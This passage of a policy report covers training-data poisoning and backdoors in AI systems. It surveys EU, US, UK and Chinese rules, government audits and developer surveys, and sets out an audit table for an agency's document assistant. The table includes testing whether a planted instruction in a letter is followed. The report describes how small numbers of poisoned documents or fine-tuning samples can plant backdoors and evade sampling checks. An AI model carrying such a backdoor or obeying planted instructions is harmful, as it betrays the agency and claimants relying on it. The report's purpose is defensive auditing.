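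The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover the foundation model that a system is built on. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template for it includes a list of the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. A lapsed domain that an attacker bought for a few dollars would probably be too small to appear.

### The American defence acts

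The U.S. Congress set more specific rules for military systems in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to put in place a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must cover model tampering, data leakage, planted instructions, malicious model files and supply chain attacks, and set standards for auditing and monitoring. The section also required a review of existing practices by 31 August, including unauthorised software used by staff and models from countries of concern. It doesn't require the department to publish either document, so outsiders may be unable to judge them.

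*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) matters more for the data supply chain because in it the U.S. Congress ordered a security framework that must explicitly address data poisoning and cover the data used to develop an AI system. The Pentagon must then change its procurement rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it follow the framework. The rules could apply to a labelling contractor such as Enabled Intelligence if labelling counts as development. They would not apply directly to a subcontractor that has no agreement with the Pentagon, so the main contractor would have to pass the requirements on. Mercor would have been such a subcontractor if the Pentagon had bought a model that Mercor's workers helped to train.

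Congress also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development. It set a June 2026 deadline for a progress update but none for finishing the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning among the risks that section 1512's policy must address, but the term is in section 1513. The closest wording in section 1512 is "supply chain attacks" and corruption. The summary could easily mislead readers into thinking that the Pentagon had a deadline for dealing with poisoning.

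Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the framework would apply to contractors partly through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for assessing defence contractors that handle certain regulated data. An assessor experienced in this work could check that a contractor encrypts its training images and limits who can relabel them, but checking whether the labels are correct requires people who can identify what the images show, such as a missile launcher.

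According to the Congressional Research Service, another section of the act requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. A separate section calls for testing standards for AI in common uses and covers publicly available models in classified settings. The act also bans DeepSeek's products from the Defense Department, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, and requires guidelines for removing them from intelligence systems. The bans are the easiest of these rules to check because an auditor only has to find out whether the software is present.

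The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027 was not yet law in early December 2026. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) describes the text that the House Armed Services Committee released on 8 December as the final version, but *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day. Section 234 of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a pilot programme for "automated data security posture management" in AI systems. Such software finds where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can open it, so the programme would probably help more with leakage than with poisoning.

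### Standards that contracts can borrow

NIST's documents matter mainly because other rules draw on them. Section 1513, for example, directs the Pentagon to use them where it can. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, revised in March 2025, names the known attacks and describes defences and their limits, but requires nothing. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as fine-tuning a model. Federal agencies already have to apply controls from that catalogue, so a finished overlay would give inspectors something specific to check.

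The British government's voluntary code of practice on AI security, from January 2025, has the most sensible provision on web data. Developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so under the code they should record the address of each page they scrape and the date and time they collected it. They can then check whether a reported attack is in their data. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025. A benefits agency could copy this provision into its contract, which would give it a much more useful promise than a certificate about "known" compromise.

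China's standards rely more on numerical thresholds. Three that took effect on 1 November 2025 cover training data, labelling and generative AI services. They are formally recommendations, but a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register the chatbot, and regulators refer to such standards in their reviews. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that preceded them, developers must reject a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. They must also check at least 4,000 randomly selected items by hand, and at least 96 percent of those must pass.

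The harmful content is largely political and social, such as calls to subvert the state. Sampling on this scale would do almost nothing against a backdoor. If an attacker had placed 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 percent chance of including even one, and the dataset would still pass if it did. The document's rule that the person who labels an item must not also review it is more useful, because a foreign intelligence service would have to bribe two people instead of one.

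### Auditing the document assistant

The table lists what an audit of the benefits agency's assistant could examine. Several items are experiments, because written procedures are poor evidence of what a system does.

| Item | What an auditor would do | Can the agency answer alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Compare the agency's list of models, datasets and suppliers with what is actually running | Partly; the vendor knows the exact model version |
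| Manuals | Compare every indexed page with the signed original, and list who can add one | Yes |
| Access to files | Log in as a caseworker who may not open a test file, and ask about it | Yes |
| Planted instructions | Put a harmless instruction in a test letter and see whether the assistant follows it | Yes |
| Fine-tuning examples | Trace each sample answer to its author and reviewer, and look for claimants' details | Yes, if the contractor kept records |
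| Foundation model | Establish which sources went into it, how the vendor filtered them and what it has found since | No |
| Paid raters | Establish which firms ranked the model's answers, and whether any has had a breach | No |
| Logs and ratings | Find out who can read them and whether anyone trains on them | Partly; the vendor may keep copies |
| Model updates | Compare answers to fixed questions before and after each change | Partly; the vendor may change the model without notice |
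| Deletion | Delete a test record, then look for it in the index, logs and backups | Partly; the vendor controls some backups |

Auditors usually check a sample of records, which can be too weak a test here. If the agency has 3,000 example answers for fine-tuning and the auditor traces 60 without finding a fault, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent have bad records (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). But 5 percent is 150 answers, more than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor through fine-tuning. Software can check the signatures on all 3,000 in seconds, so there is no reason to sample them. A dishonest contractor's answers could still have perfect records, so somebody who knows the benefit rules should also read the answers, or at least those from contractors new to the agency.

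The agency cannot answer the questions about the foundation model and the raters without the vendor. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, shows that a company has assigned responsibilities and reviews its own work, but not what is in a dataset. An outside auditor bound to secrecy could examine the vendor's records and report only its findings to the agency, if the contract gives access to training data and to the vendor's own suppliers. The NSA and its partners suggest that buyers review a vendor's security claims before accepting a model, "if possible". The agency also has the most bargaining power then, because it can still choose another vendor.

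### What government auditors have found

GAO, the congressional auditor, has examined one real system closely enough to compare with the NSA-led guidance. In February 2024 it reported on a tool that CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, used to find personal information in reports of cyber threats before sharing them. GAO measured the tool against 11 practices from its own framework for accountable AI. CISA had fully followed four and partly followed five. It had not followed the other two, which were to document where the development data came from and to assess how reliable that data was. Fifteen months later CISA co-wrote the NSA-led guidance, whose first practice is to track data provenance.

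The missing records concerned a government agency's own system, which suggests that vendor secrecy is not the only obstacle. But this was one fairly small tool, and the finding doesn't mean that its data was bad.

A wider GAO review from December 2023 suggests that many agencies would fail the first item in the audit table. Of the 23 agencies it examined, 20 reported a total of about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but 15 of those 20 had incomplete or inaccurate inventories. Agencies have had time to improve since then, but they have also adopted many more systems.

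In a 2020 audit, the Pentagon's inspector general found that military organisations and contractors did not consistently apply basic security controls to the data behind their AI projects. Some of those audited did not enforce strong passwords, for example, or check their networks for unusual activity. This evidence is old, but it concerns the kind of place where somebody might relabel launchers as lorries, and finding or fixing the failures required no special knowledge of AI.

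These three reviews examined inventories, records and security controls. None tested a dataset for poisoning, so they don't show how common it is.

### What buyers and developers report

Surveys are weaker evidence than audits, as ISMS.online's implausible figure for how many businesses had suffered data poisoning showed. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University cybersecurity centre GCSCC, uses a more careful but very small survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, conducted before a workshop in September 2025. It reports that 78 percent had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, and that 28 percent had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

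Those percentages are 14 people and five people. The study describes the 28 percent as a share of organisations, but no whole number of the 13 organisations equals 28 percent, so the figure may count two colleagues who described the same change of vendor. The respondents' employers included Microsoft, Cisco and Fortinet, which sell AI or security products, and the Oxford centre that helped to run the study. The work is meant to help protect critical infrastructure, but the survey has no separate result for the companies that operate that infrastructure.

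The workshop's explanation for poor visibility is more valuable than the percentages. Participants described suppliers who do not reveal their security practices, a lack of agreed measures for judging them, and trial projects that staff start without any controls. The study also lists outsourced labelling as an area of unclear responsibility, because errors become hard to trace once a model has learned from them. Its five real incidents include a leaked model and malicious software packages, but no poisoned training data. The three longer case studies describe general types of attack and do not investigate actual events.

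*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an unrelated paper with the same main title, draws on much more evidence. Nguyen, Le and Babar studied what developers of open AI projects complain about on Hugging Face and GitHub. They collected 2.2 million discussions and trained a small language model to pick out those about security, which gave 312,868 posts. They then read and classified a random sample of 753, after discarding another 116 that were not about security.

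| Subject | Problems recorded | Solutions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Software and systems | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Only 77 of the problems, or 5 percent, involved data, and 48 of those were about exposure. Among the other 29, one user had found malicious web addresses and phishing sites in an image dataset, and another had a model that inserted unwanted links after fine-tuning on badly prepared text. All six solutions to data problems aimed to protect confidentiality by anonymising data or filtering outputs. Developers in the sample proposed nothing specifically for corrupted data, although some recommended general measures such as verifying signatures on software.

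Like the breach records, the low count is poor evidence that data poisoning is rare, because developers report only what they notice. The definition of a security problem was also broad. The largest group, with 325 cases, was incompatible software that caused crashes and similar faults. The shortage of solutions is more informative, because it concerns problems people had already found.

Nguyen and colleagues could link only 320 of the 312,868 posts, about 0.1 percent, to an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many of the others probably described problems too minor for an entry, but an agency that monitors only the catalogue will miss most of what developers are discussing. The researchers suggest that AI bills of materials should record known weaknesses and data-quality problems, which would give buyers some of this information.

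### The White House deadlines

Outside auditors may soon be working at the companies that agencies know least about. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The accord had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies accepted in December:

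| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

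The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but Stan notes that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish.

None of the five commitments mentions training data. An auditor whose job is "model safety" might test only the finished model and so miss a well-hidden backdoor. The plan for technical controls could bring training data within the auditors' remit. It will cover areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a short report by the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Cybersecurity controls could well cover who may alter a training set, but they need not cover what a company collects from the web. The January standards should make this clearer, if the companies publish them.

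Each company will choose its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits, but financial auditors work to detailed standards and a regulator inspects their work. The five commitments provide for neither. The Commerce Department's AI centre is the obvious public body to help. It tested DeepSeek's models when it was called CAISI, and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

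The accord also leaves out a large part of the supply chain. Microsoft and Amazon, which host many government systems, are not among the six companies, and neither are labelling firms such as Mercor. An agency that uses a model from one of the six should ask to see the auditor's terms of reference before the audit starts, and ask the company to have the audit cover its training data, its filters and the firms that supplied its labels. The agency has some leverage as a customer, but the company can refuse because the commitments are voluntary.
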